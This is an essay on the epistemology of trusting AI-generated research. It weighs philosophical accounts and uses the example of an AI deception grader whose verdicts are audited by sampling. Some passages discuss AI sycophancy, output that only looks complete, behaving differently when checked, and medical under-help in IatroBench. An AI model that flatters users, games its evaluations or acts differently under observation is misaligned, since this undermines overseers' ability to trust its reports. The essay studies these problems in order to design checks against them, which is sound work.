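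The proposal can't settle the dispute about assurance. Bell lists sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's decisions, and being a fitting target for resentment among the qualities AI systems lack. Assurance theorists could reply that these qualities are what make a speaker's word worth having, and that treating a system as if it had them gives the reader no one to complain to.

### Belief and the thermometer

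Pritchard argues that generative AI deserves neither the trust people place in a person nor the trust they place in an object. He says a trustworthy informant must at least present what they believe to be true, and illustrates this with Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but a pupil who had given up his creationist upbringing because of her lessons would feel betrayed to learn that she didn't believe them.

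Unlike the teacher, generative AI cannot believe or disbelieve anything, in Pritchard's view, because it mimics human reasoning without understanding the language it uses. That makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. People trust it as they would a person, which he blames on the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to read thought into humanlike output.

The claim that generative AI lacks understanding is disputed. Pritchard reports a general consensus in its favor but acknowledges some dissent. Bell also presumes that current systems lack mental states, but notes that some philosophers are more optimistic and that functionalist theories seem to leave the possibility open. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, such as guiding inference and action. On their view, a system might have acquired beliefs by learning to imitate people.

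This dispute matters less than it seems for deciding whether to believe an AI system's results. Pritchard himself says that pupils should rely on a teacher who doesn't meet his condition. An AI system's results might be worth believing even if it has no beliefs, and any beliefs it does have might be false.

### Right 99 times in 100

The other half of Pritchard's argument is that trusting an object requires the outcome to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. The parachute is statistically reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it.

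He holds that knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he says she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the correct numbers.

Pritchard argues that generative AI is like the flawed parachute. It usually gives accurate answers, but it also hallucinates, presenting invented information as fact, sometimes with invented sources. When a user points out the error, the system usually retracts it at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that it was neither confused nor lying, since a liar would have stuck to the story. He thinks such errors come from a lack of any concern for truth, which he calls "epistemic indifference", a term he takes from Johan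 Fredrikzon.

The retractions are weak evidence of indifference. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. A system that gives up correct answers under pressure as readily as false ones would retract an error whatever had caused it. But Pritchard doesn't need to show indifference, because an LLM that could easily give false answers is an unsafe source whatever the reason.

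It is less clear what safety adds to a low chance of error. Suppose 99 of a manufacturer's 100 parachutes are perfect and one will never open. A jumper who takes one at random runs the same 1 per cent risk as with Pritchard's parachute. Still, there is good reason to worry more about Pritchard's fragile design, because its 99 per cent record comes from particular conditions and a little damp might reduce it to 80 per cent.

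AI systems can be fragile in this way. Pritchard describes pairs of images that look identical to people, yet a system describes one correctly and gets the other completely wrong. A high score on one set of images may therefore not predict performance on another set that looks the same. The laboratory with the 12 flagged conversations could test for this by rewording the grading instructions slightly and running the grader again. A jump to 40 flagged conversations would show that the first count was fragile. If the grader flags the same 12, the count is stable, though the grader may be repeating its mistakes.

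Pritchard's conclusion is also about knowledge, and a belief can be justified without being knowledge. Many people would say the ticket holder is justified in believing she has lost, even if she doesn't know it. A laboratory might likewise have good reason to act on an AI system's result that falls short of his standard for knowledge, particularly if waiting for a better result would do harm.

### Output that has passed a check

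Whether a source is safe also depends on what counts as the source. Zimmerman raises this problem for Lackey with the case of a man who trusts an unreliable bird expert because a normally reliable friend recommended her. Relying on what this expert says about birds is an unreliable method, but the man is also relying on people his friend recommends, which is a reliable one. Similarly, someone who relies on an AI system's paper that has passed a thorough check is relying both on AI text and on text that has passed such a check.

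Pritchard allows for this. He denies only that trusting generative AI is by itself a route to knowledge, and says that people who check its output for errors can acquire knowledge with its help. This greatly limits how far his argument applies to AI-generated research, because it covers the raw output but not every procedure that includes it. Similarly, the client of the audited tax adviser relied on the adviser and the audit together.

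His own parachute example shows how a check can help. Skydivers carry a reserve chute so they can survive if the main one fails. If each chute fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if half the failures come from a fault that affects both chutes, such as a packer making the same mistake twice, both fail about once in 200. Having one AI system check another's work carries the same risk if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

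A check also makes output safe only in the respects it covers. A program that looks up every reference in an AI-written paper can catch invented references but not misdescriptions of real studies. A program that verifies every step of a formal proof covers much more, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

Repeated attempts can defeat a check that rarely fails on a single attempt. Suppose a check wrongly passes one bad result in 100. If an AI system submits 200 different bad results and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 87 per cent. A reader who sees only the result that passed would not know how many had failed.

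Random sampling poses a harder problem for the idea of safety. Suppose people read a random 300 of the 988 conversations that the grader did not flag and find no deception. If the grader had missed 24 deceptive conversations, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 6,700. The laboratory now seems to know that the grader did not miss 24. Yet a lottery ticket can have far longer odds, and Pritchard denies that odds alone let its holder know that she has lost.

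He could reply that, as with the two parachutes, two things would have to go wrong here, since the grader and the sample would both have to miss the conversations. But if the grader is as fragile as he thinks, it could easily have missed them, and a different random sample could have missed them too. On that reading, the laboratory would lack knowledge by his standard even after a careful check. When deciding whether to release the model, the laboratory would do better to ask what chance of error is acceptable, given the harm that a missed deception could do.

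## The view that well-supported reliance is enough

When we ask what chance of error is acceptable in an AI grader, we treat it as something to measure, much as an engineer treats a pressure gauge. Some philosophers think good measurements can justify belief without any trust in the source. Edouard Machery goes further and thinks scientists don't need to trust each other either.

### Hitters who usually miss

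Hardwig and Wilholt infer from the division of labour in science that scientists must trust the colleagues they depend on. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, accepts the dependence but rejects the inference. He defines trusting someone as acting and believing on the assumption that they will succeed at something. A scientist who reports a result succeeds if she has good reasons for it. Machery doesn't require the report to be true, because he thinks most reports outside the mature sciences would then fail. Relying on someone means assuming only that they can succeed and are trying to. They need not be likely to succeed, and they may be trying out of self-interest.

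Machery defines these terms unusually. He uses "trust" to mean assuming that someone will perform as expected, which is roughly what other philosophers call reliance, and "reliance" to mean something that involves assuming less.

Machery illustrates this with baseball, where even the best hitters rarely hit the ball more than 350 times in 1,000. Ty Cobb, one of the greatest, averaged .366 over 24 years. A manager who assumed that his best hitter would succeed would usually be wrong, and he would not bet on it at even odds. He still puts the hitter in the line-up because the hitter can hit and tries to. Batting averages are good indicators of who can hit, gut feelings are poor ones, and horoscopes are worse still. Machery concludes that we are justified in relying on a scientist's report if our reliance rests on real indicators that she is competent and intends to base her report on good reasons.

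Machery applies this to a senior researcher who discovered that a postdoctoral fellow in her laboratory had been making up data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting early results. If science required trust, she would have to give up research or keep trusting people without justification. Machery's alternative, "Rely on, and verify," is for her to rely on her colleagues and check what they give her.

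But reliance in Machery's sense supports something weaker than belief. Someone who trusts a speaker believes what she says unless something counts against it, whereas someone who merely relies on her believes only that it might be true. In Machery's example, a stranger who is not sure of the way tells a lost hiker that the village is to the east. The hiker has good reason to walk east but not to believe that the village is there, so he sets off but will ask again if he meets someone else.

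A laboratory could use AI-generated results in this way to decide what to investigate next, but it would not be sensible to release a model just because the reported deception rate might be right. To believe the rate, the laboratory needs evidence of how often the grader is correct, and Machery's account does not require that evidence.

### Whether an AI system tries

Machery wrote his account for people, but the part about ability applies easily to AI systems. A laboratory can test whether a grader can recognize deception by giving it conversations whose correct grades are known. The part about trying is harder to apply, because if Bell is right that current AI systems have no intentions, they do not try to do anything, at least in the ordinary sense.

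The condition still has a purpose. A test of competence shows what a source can do, and assuming that the source is trying lets us infer that it used that ability this time. The postdoctoral fellow may have been able to run the experiments. Likewise, a grader that does well on a test might process only the first half of a very long conversation and still return "honest".

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, suggest setting aside whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions and asking only whether their output functions as if they had the relevant property. On this approach, an AI grader counts as trying if its work stays directed at well-founded grades even when it could more easily produce something that looks acceptable.

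To test for that, a laboratory could make 20 of the 1,000 transcript files unreadable. A grader directed at well-founded grades would return 980 grades and report 20 gaps, but one directed at a complete-looking table would return 1,000 grades. The laboratory could also hint in its instructions that it expects a low deception rate, then check whether the verdicts change. A system that passed both tests might still have no intentions, but the laboratory would have the evidence it wanted from intentions.

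The evidence for relying on an AI grader would have to make up for the absence of some familiar indicators. Machery allows that a scientist may try only out of self-interest, so her wish for a career is some evidence that she is trying. This evidence is missing for an AI grader because it has no career to lose.

### Computational reliabilism

The best-known account of how evidence can justify believing the results of an opaque process is about computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the sceptical worry that if researchers had to check every step of a simulation, they could never be justified in believing its result, because there are too many steps for anyone to check.

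Computational reliabilism adapts Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes someone a good espresso today and they can use it again, their next cup will probably be good too. If an unreliable machine makes a good cup by luck, the next one is less likely to be good. Computational reliabilism likewise holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation tends to produce true results.

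Durán and Formanek add a requirement. For Goldman, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. A laboratory that picked a good grader by luck would then be justified in believing its grades. Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for thinking that their ways of establishing reliability are themselves reliable. They describe four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
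- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques for building simulations have records, and a technique that has worked well gives some support to the next simulation that uses it.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts judge whether the assumptions are sensible and whether the results fall within the expected range.

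Verification and validation are usually the strongest of these sources because they rest on mathematics. Expert knowledge is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but climate science relies on it more because data for validation are scarce.

Their example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into cells connected by travel. The two simulations predicted very similar peak times. The cell-based simulation predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill, which the modellers traced to its simpler model of who meets whom. The comparison therefore supported the predicted timing but exposed a weakness in the estimate of how many people would fall ill.

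Durán and Formanek say that their account can extend to other uses of computers if suitable methods are available. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports that Durán and Karin Jongsma have since used the four sources to defend trust in opaque medical AI. The sources apply unevenly to an AI grader. An epidemic simulation starts from equations, and a programmer can check whether the code solves them. No equations define deception, so the laboratory cannot check the grader's network in this way. It can verify only the ordinary software around the network, for instance by checking that the software sends every transcript to the grader once and counts the flags correctly.

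Whether reliance is well supported therefore depends mostly on validation, and AI evaluators can do badly when validated. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a test of whether AI systems withhold medical help that people need. A physician and an AI judge both rated the answers for harm, and the AI judge gave a score of zero to 73 per cent of the answers that the physician had rated harmful. Their agreement was barely better than chance. Nobody could have detected this from the AI judge's scores alone, because the judge gave a zero both to harmless answers and to answers whose harm it missed.

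Robustness analysis is easy to do with AI graders, since a laboratory can run several of them on the same transcripts. But their agreement is strong evidence only if the models differ in structure and not merely in their settings. Rewording the instructions to one grader is more like changing a setting. Using graders from different developers is better, though their training data may overlap. Expert knowledge helps least with new kinds of models, where the laboratory most needs it, because nobody has much idea what deception rate to expect from them.

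The four sources must also be reliable. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is useless if its supposedly random starting arrangement came from a faulty generator. Someone has to check the generator, then whatever they used to check it. Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Koskinen would want it to end with people who can answer for their work. For the grader, it probably does end with people, who read transcripts and compare their own grades with the grader's. The reliabilist values their reading because it is accurate, whether or not anyone could penalize them for doing it badly.

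### When an AI system only makes suggestions

Sometimes researchers need much less evidence. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they support them. He argues that opacity causes trouble only in justification.

One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians had imagined a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots but had not found one. Researchers trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. They then measured how much each geometric property influenced its predictions. Three stood out, and the mathematicians used them to formulate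 a conjecture. The network's accuracy gave them a reason to look for a connection, but it played no part in proving one.

The same distinction applies to the deception report. If the laboratory treats the 12 flags as suggestions about which conversations to read, the grader's opacity does no harm, because a person who reads a conversation can see for herself whether it is deceptive. The verdict that the other 988 conversations are honest is a finding, so it needs support. In general, people can follow up a fault that an AI tester reports, but a report of no faults needs support because it gives them nothing specific to check.

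Suggestions can do some harm in large numbers. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 hypotheses, all false, and researchers test each with a method that wrongly supports a false hypothesis one time in 20. About 25 will pass. The researchers can correct for this if they know that 500 were tested, but someone who sees only the 25 that passed cannot.

Duede is much stricter about findings. He accepts that a network's accuracy on new data is evidence, but says it typically falls short of what most disciplines demand. In a companion article, he argues that "brute inductive considerations", such as past reliability alone, cannot ground reliance on deep learning. Computational reliabilists could reply that a record of past success is only one of their four sources. But verification is mostly unavailable and expert knowledge is weak, so a laboratory that validates a grader relies heavily on the grader's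 record. Whether that is enough is also disputed for systems that nobody can explain.

### The recipe machine from another planet

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues against the common government view that AI systems must be explainable if people are to trust them. He accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation, but argues that these kinds are not appropriate for AI. Trusting a friend to look after a cat out of goodwill, for example, requires some understanding of why she acts as she does. Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in that way because they don't have the right sort of minds. He argues that more moderate kinds of trust, such as the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, suit AI and don't require explanations.

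In a 2025 radio interview, the Philosopher's Zone episode *AI, reliability and trust*, Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and with use the finder learns that it is very good at matching their tastes. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but relying on it seems fine. Baron says the same of an AI system that diagnoses diseases. Doctors can measure how often it is right, and whether it does as well in Australia as in America, without looking inside it. An explanation would make the system easier to rely on, but he does not think one is strictly necessary.

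Ning Fan replied that opacity makes a system an inappropriate object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defended Baron and argued that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows. Robertson describes Baron's claim as conditional on "a sound inductive basis".

That condition is easy to meet with the recipe machine, because its owner eats the results and can tell by the end of the evening whether a recipe was bad. Someone who reads a grader's report has no such feedback. If the grader calls a deceptive conversation honest, the reader sees no sign of the error, so even 50 such reports in a row don't amount to a record of success. Baron seems right that a record can justify reliance on an unexplained system, but the record must consist of results that somebody has compared with the truth.

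An explanation can also be more useful than Baron's example suggests. If researchers could show that a grader responds mainly to words such as "honestly" and "to be frank", they would know that it will miss deceptions that contain no such words, even if none had yet occurred. Without the explanation, they would find this out only by encountering such a failure.

Baron and Machery give different advice about how to treat a source with a good record. Baron says an unquestioning attitude lets people get on with their work, while Machery wants scientists to keep questioning the data and analyses they receive. The senior researcher stopped reviewing data because the early results were good, so her case supports Machery's advice.

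### Which answers to believe

A record also says little about individual results. If a system is right 95 times in 100, its user still doesn't know which five answers are wrong. Karnatak and colleagues therefore ask when a particular person has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output, which they call warranted reliance. They take it for granted that the system must be accurate, and add three conditions, none of which can make up for a failure in another:

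- **Epistemic humility.** The system makes clear where an output is uncertain or needs checking, and does not drop the warning when the user asks for confirmation.
- **Epistemic access.** The user can in practice inspect what an output is based on, question it and have it corrected.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not discount what people know, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

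In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court penalized two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues agree that the lawyers should have checked, but they also count two failures of humility by ChatGPT, one when it presented the cases and another when it vouched for them.

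Access requires more than a list of sources. An evaluation of three legal research tools found invented or misused sources in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A reader can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but checking whether a real case supports the claim means reading it and knowing enough law to interpret it.

The three conditions are probably not all necessary for justified belief. The recipe machine gives no warnings and cannot be questioned, but its owner still has good reason to expect a decent dinner. Warnings and inspectable sources matter more when each mistake is serious and people can't tell from the record which answers are wrong. The condition about injustice bears on justified belief as well as fairness. In IatroBench, five AI systems gave more complete guidance when a question seemed to come from a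 physician than when it seemed to come from a patient, although the clinical facts were the same. Someone who had tested these systems only while posing as a physician would have overestimated the help that patients get.

### What 300 transcripts establish

The laboratory can start a record for its grader by rechecking some of the grader's work. Suppose people read 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and find that the grader was right about every one. If its error rate were p, the chance of a sample with no errors would be about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. A grader with a higher error rate would produce such a sample less often, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent. Statisticians approximate this bound as 3/n after n cases without an error, a shortcut called the rule of three.

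An error rate of 1 per cent allows about 10 wrong grades in 1,000, which is nearly as many as the 12 deceptions in the report. The true number of deceptions could therefore be as low as 2, if all 10 errors were false alarms, or as high as 22, if all 10 were misses. The limit for this batch is slightly tighter, because people have already checked nearly a third of it. An exact calculation puts it at 8 wrong grades, which narrows the range to between 4 and 20 deceptions.

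People could learn more from the same amount of reading. Reading all 12 flagged conversations takes little time and removes the false alarms. If the laboratory then reads a sample of 300 of the other 988 and finds no deception, the grader has probably missed no more than 8 cases. If all 12 flags were right, the total number of deceptive conversations is probably between 12 and 20. A much lower limit requires far more reading. To be equally confident that at most one of the 1,000 grades is wrong, people would have to read nearly 780 transcripts without finding an error.

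This small audit would easily expose a grader as poor as the AI judge in IatroBench. If the deception grader missed 73 per cent of deceptions and raised no false alarms, its 12 flags would imply about 44 deceptions in total, and a random 300 transcripts would contain about 10 of the 32 it missed. An accuracy figure alone might not expose such a grader. If 12 conversations in 1,000 are deceptive, a grader that labels every conversation honest is right 98.8 per cent of the time.

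All these figures hold only if the people who recheck the transcripts make no mistakes. If they overlook half of the grader's errors, the upper bound doubles to about 2 per cent, or 20 wrong grades in 1,000.

### From one batch to the next

The laboratory can believe the grader's next report without reading another 300 transcripts only if the next batch is similar to the last one. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. A grader might do well on conversations about refunds and badly on programming sessions, where the deception may be a false claim to have run a test. The batches have to be alike in whatever affects the grader's errors, which is hard to identify without an explanation of how the grader works. The safest course is to start a new record for each new kind of task.

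The grader must also stay the same. Goldman's espresso drinker can expect another good cup only if they still have the same machine, but a developer may replace the model behind a grader without changing the grader's name. New instructions or a new tool can also change its behaviour. The laboratory can keep using one version, or it can keep a set of transcripts with known grades and have the grader mark them again after every change. A small set will reveal only large changes.

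Finally, the grader's behaviour must not depend on whether anyone is checking. An espresso machine makes the same coffee whether or not its owner is about to taste it, but people behave differently when they are being checked, and AI systems may too. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If test transcripts are shorter and tidier than ordinary ones, a grader may do better on them, and its test record will then overstate how well it does the rest of its work.

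A random sample solves this problem for the batch it comes from if the laboratory draws it after the grading. The grader cannot have taken extra care with those 300 transcripts, because nobody had chosen them yet. The upper bound therefore holds whether or not the grader tries in Machery's sense, and regardless of what it would have done if it could have recognized a test.

The laboratory has to keep sampling later batches, though it can read fewer transcripts from each. If it reads 30 from each of ten equally large batches and finds no errors in the 300, it can put the grader's average error rate over the ten batches at no more than about 1 per cent. The bound for any single batch is looser, at about 10 per cent. If the laboratory then stops sampling, and the grader works differently when nobody is going to check, the ten clean samples don't show how accurate it will be on the eleventh batch.

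## The view that a human or an institution can answer for AI work

Someone at the laboratory decides how many of the grader's transcripts people will reread, and when they can stop. If the deception rate turns out to be wrong, that person has to explain the decision, even though the grader isn't accountable to anyone. So perhaps a person or an institution can answer for the AI system's work, and the system itself doesn't need to be accountable. Koskinen doubts that anyone can do this properly if nobody fully understands how the system works. In 2024, she and the philosopher Uwe Peters debated whether the person who answers for a system needs that understanding.

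### Responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first points out that many AI programs are not opaque. A scientist can follow every step of a decision tree made up of yes-or-no questions about a bird. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as wing lengths and beak colours, simple models often perform as well as neural networks, so scientists can choose a tool they understand. However, this evidence doesn't cover photographs, which are what the gull team has.

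Peters says that "taking responsibility" for an opaque system could mean either understanding everything relevant in the computations that lead to an output, or being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He thinks Koskinen's conclusion depends on requiring full understanding. Nobody can fully understand a large neural network's computations in this way, but its developers can design, monitor and control it.

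He illustrates this with the parent of a three-year-old. The parent often can't say why the child acts as he does, and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI system. But if the child damages someone's property, the parent is usually liable. So people can, and sometimes must, take responsibility for something whose workings they don't understand.

This example only partly supports Peters. Suppose the child breaks a neighbour's window and later reports seeing a fox in the garden. The parent has to pay for the window, but that gives the neighbour no reason to believe the report. The neighbour would have a reason if the parent could say that the child has often seen foxes and has never mistaken a dog for one. The parent can say this without knowing anything about the child's brain, which supports Peters. But the parent's knowledge of the child's record makes the report believable,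 not the parent's liability.

Peters also argues that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen accepts that researchers are not fully aware of the assumptions behind their own work. If responsibility required full understanding, an ornithologist couldn't take responsibility even for his own identifications, which Peters finds absurd. Scientific communities manage without such understanding by training researchers, giving them reporting guidelines and testing their results. He thinks developers can control AI systems from outside in much the same way, and independent auditors can check that they have done so.

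He acknowledges one difference, which is that a researcher who explains a decision can hold himself to the explanation afterwards. If the ornithologist says he relies on the wing tips, he can make sure to look at them next time. Current tools for explaining AI systems don't change how those systems behave, so the developers have to make the correction. A company can do this by retraining its own classifier, but that is less help to a gull team that downloaded one.

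### Informed responsibility and liability

Peters also objected that, on Koskinen's view, a developer could deny responsibility for a harmful product by pointing out that it is opaque. Koskinen replied that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for such tools, but in her view they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. According to her reply, as quoted in Peters's rejoinder, this requires someone who can describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Without such a person, nobody can guarantee that the value judgements involved were acceptable.

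Her distinction answers the charge that she excuses companies. A company might have to compensate people harmed by its classifier and still be unable to explain why the classifier counted a particular bird in fog as rare.

Peters was not satisfied. He thinks developers are epistemically as well as morally responsible, because they choose the training data, test the model, look for errors and retrain it. These choices affect the model's accuracy, which is an epistemic matter. Some uncertainty about the basis of the outputs remains, but people also hold empirical scientists responsible for conclusions they draw from incomplete evidence.

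Peters asks what a human expert offers when someone challenges her judgment. In his example, a neuroradiologist makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a patient's brain scans. She points to the plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her earlier classifications were highly accurate. These are strong reasons to accept her diagnosis, although she has not described everything that went on in her mind. Peters argues that software for explaining AI outputs can in principle provide similar reasons, by highlighting the features that most influenced a classification and reporting how the model was trained and how accurate it has been.

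The radiologist's training and record are evidence of a kind that computational reliabilists already accept. The plaques are a public reason in Koskinen's sense, because another radiologist can look at the scan and disagree. Software that highlights part of an image gives less than this. If it highlights the wing tips in a photograph of a gull, the team knows which part of the image influenced the classifier, but not whether the classifier responded to the pattern on the feathers or to the fog around them.

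Developers can narrow this down by experiment. They can cover the wing tips and see whether the classifier does worse, compare several explanation methods, or make small changes to the picture. If a feature has too much influence or none, they can change the training data, retrain the model and test it again. Peters accepts that no single method is foolproof and recommends using several together. These experiments also address part of Koskinen's concern about value judgements, since they can show whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore, such as a patient's race.

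In his rejoinder, Peters denies that he considers reliability sufficient. He also requires that experts have validated the model, that scientists have helped design it, that developers keep monitoring it, and that its explanations are understandable and sufficiently faithful to how it works. He adds that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so research that uses opaque AI might satisfy the necessary trust view, though perhaps less fully than research by people alone.

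Full understanding seems too much to ask, since human scientists don't have it either. Koskinen is also right that liability is too little. Peters proposes something in between, but it requires a combination of abilities that are often split among different people. The developer designs the classifier, the gull team sees how it handles birds in fog, and a company that runs it online can replace it overnight. Nobody can answer for the count of rare gulls, because each can answer for only part of the process. Peters himself attributes the real problem with AI-based science to missing institutions. Developers, companies and scientists have not yet agreed on how to record design choices, test whether a tool suits a task, and audit it for errors.

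### Who may be an author

Scientific publishing already uses authorship to establish who answers for a piece of research. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, several papers listed it as a co-author. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes opposing early reactions. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough, while Thorp argued that researchers shouldn't use AI at all in preparing manuscripts. Most journals took a middle position, allowing researchers to use AI if they disclose it but not to list it as an author.

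In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, told journals to require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce a paper. Under its rules, authors must take responsibility for planning the research, analysing the data and checking the text. More recent norms are more detailed. *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, makes human authors solely accountable for everything in a paper, including anything an AI system wrote, coded or analysed. They must verify its citations, data, code, statistical claims and conclusions.

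In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock explains why such a rule can make sense even when the author did not write the words. He thinks responsible authorship depends less on writing a paper than on authorizing it as a fair representation of the evidence. A scientist who lets a colleague draft the whole text can still be its author in this sense, as long as she knows the evidence.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) apply the rule to systems that can plan and carry out research tasks without constant supervision. They argue that such agents cannot be authors because the agents are not morally responsible for what they do. Approving a paper for publication also requires the ability to consent, which they think an AI agent lacks. The people who use the agent therefore have three duties.

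People who answer for AI work must oversee the system closely, treating it like a graduate student who will make mistakes and needs criticism. They must disclose what it did, including its name and version. They must also remain accountable after publication by answering questions from scientists and the public, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper if necessary, and responding to allegations of misconduct.

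Disclosure can become an empty formality if it covers every use of AI. Véronique Kiermer, the chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, made this point about spelling and language corrections. Resnik and colleagues would require disclosure only of substantial, deliberate uses. They also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, so that people could find out whether a system tends to make a particular error. The number would identify the agent as a serial number identifies a microscope, without making it an author.

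### When the human did too little to be an author

Resnik and colleagues begin their paper with a scientist who assigns a project to an AI agent. Two weeks later, the agent has collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads it, likes it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. The agent cannot be an author under the rules, and the scientist has arguably done too little to be one, so perhaps nobody is eligible.

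Their solution is to keep the rule and change how people do the research. People should take part from the beginning and at each important decision. If it is too late for that, someone could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation of the results. These additions are not equally useful to readers. An audit might reveal that the agent used only 30,000 of the gull team's 40,000 photographs, whereas another interpretation would leave the mistake in place. A person could contribute enough to be listed as an author without finding out whether the results are sound.

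Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, objects that the rule does not describe scientific practice. He agrees that AI systems can't answer for papers, but denies that scientific authorship requires anyone to. The gull team makes this plausible. Its statistician is an author of the paper, but if someone challenges a bird's identification, he can only refer them to the ornithologist.

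Levy sets out three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship. They could keep it and exclude AI, which would require large changes in how scientists assign authorship. Or they could ask each author to answer only for his or her own intellectual contribution. The third option works for the gull team as long as a person answers for each part of the work. If an AI agent replaces the ornithologist, nobody answers for the work on the birds unless one of the other researchers agrees to. So even if no author has to answer for a whole paper, readers still have reason to ask who answers for each part.

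Resnik and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that somebody must be accountable if data turn out to be irreproducible or someone suspects fabrication, and since the agent can't be, its user must be. They concede that this may seem harsh, because people do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misdeeds, but they think leaving nobody responsible would be indefensible. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* lists such gaps in responsibility among the risks of using these agents.

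This is a good reason to assign responsibility to someone, but it doesn't mean that person knows whether the paper is right. If a student fabricates data, the head of the laboratory can be at fault for poor supervision without knowing that the data were false. Readers who trusted the paper because her name was on it would have been misled, even though the right person was held responsible.

American federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even if they intended no wrong. Resnik and colleagues argue that doing research with AI without reviewing its output is reckless. They accept that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions would need guidance on how to tell recklessness from negligence. A duty to review would at least stop people from signing papers they had not read. But someone could read the gull paper carefully and still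 not notice the missing 10,000 photographs, because the text would be the same with or without them.

### Mathematics without a human author

In October 2026, OpenAI put more than 700 mathematical papers online in a single evening. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the papers reported advances related to three of the Millennium Prize Problems, among many other results. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, drawing on coverage by the journal *Science*, reports that the papers named an AI system as their only author. OpenAI claimed no academic credit for them and invited scientists to review and interpret them.

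The Israeli news site ynet reported in *ההישג המטורף של OpenAI* that the papers offered solutions to 377 problems, and that OpenAI also described how the model had found ten of the solutions. Their subjects included algebra, number theory, computer science, mathematical logic and topology. Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians told *Science* that they could not understand many of the proofs. An independent panel of mathematicians advising on such releases called this one the beginning of human understanding, not its completion.

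OpenAI followed one of the usual authorship rules by not listing employees as authors when they hadn't done the work, but it broke another by listing AI as an author. No named person vouched for the proofs' correctness. That matters less when a theorem has a complete formal proof, since readers can run it through a proof checker.

Even a formal proof does not verify everything in a paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

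A mathematician who had written both could have said whether they were meant to be the same proof. OpenAI could only suggest a possibility, much as outsiders could have. It is partly accountable, because it can correct the paper and its reputation may suffer if it doesn't, but it is less able to explain why its model wrote what it did.

A similar difficulty arose over credit. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. A human author facing that accusation can say what he has read and when he had the idea, though he may lie or forget. To answer it for an AI system, the company would have to search the training data and the material the system used. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, doubted that OpenAI had done enough of this kind of checking for so many results at once.

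Commenting on the October papers, David Resnik told *Science* that people cannot morally take responsibility for something they don't understand, and that if humans can't understand an AI system's work, nobody should publish it. He wants scientists to oversee such a system step by step.

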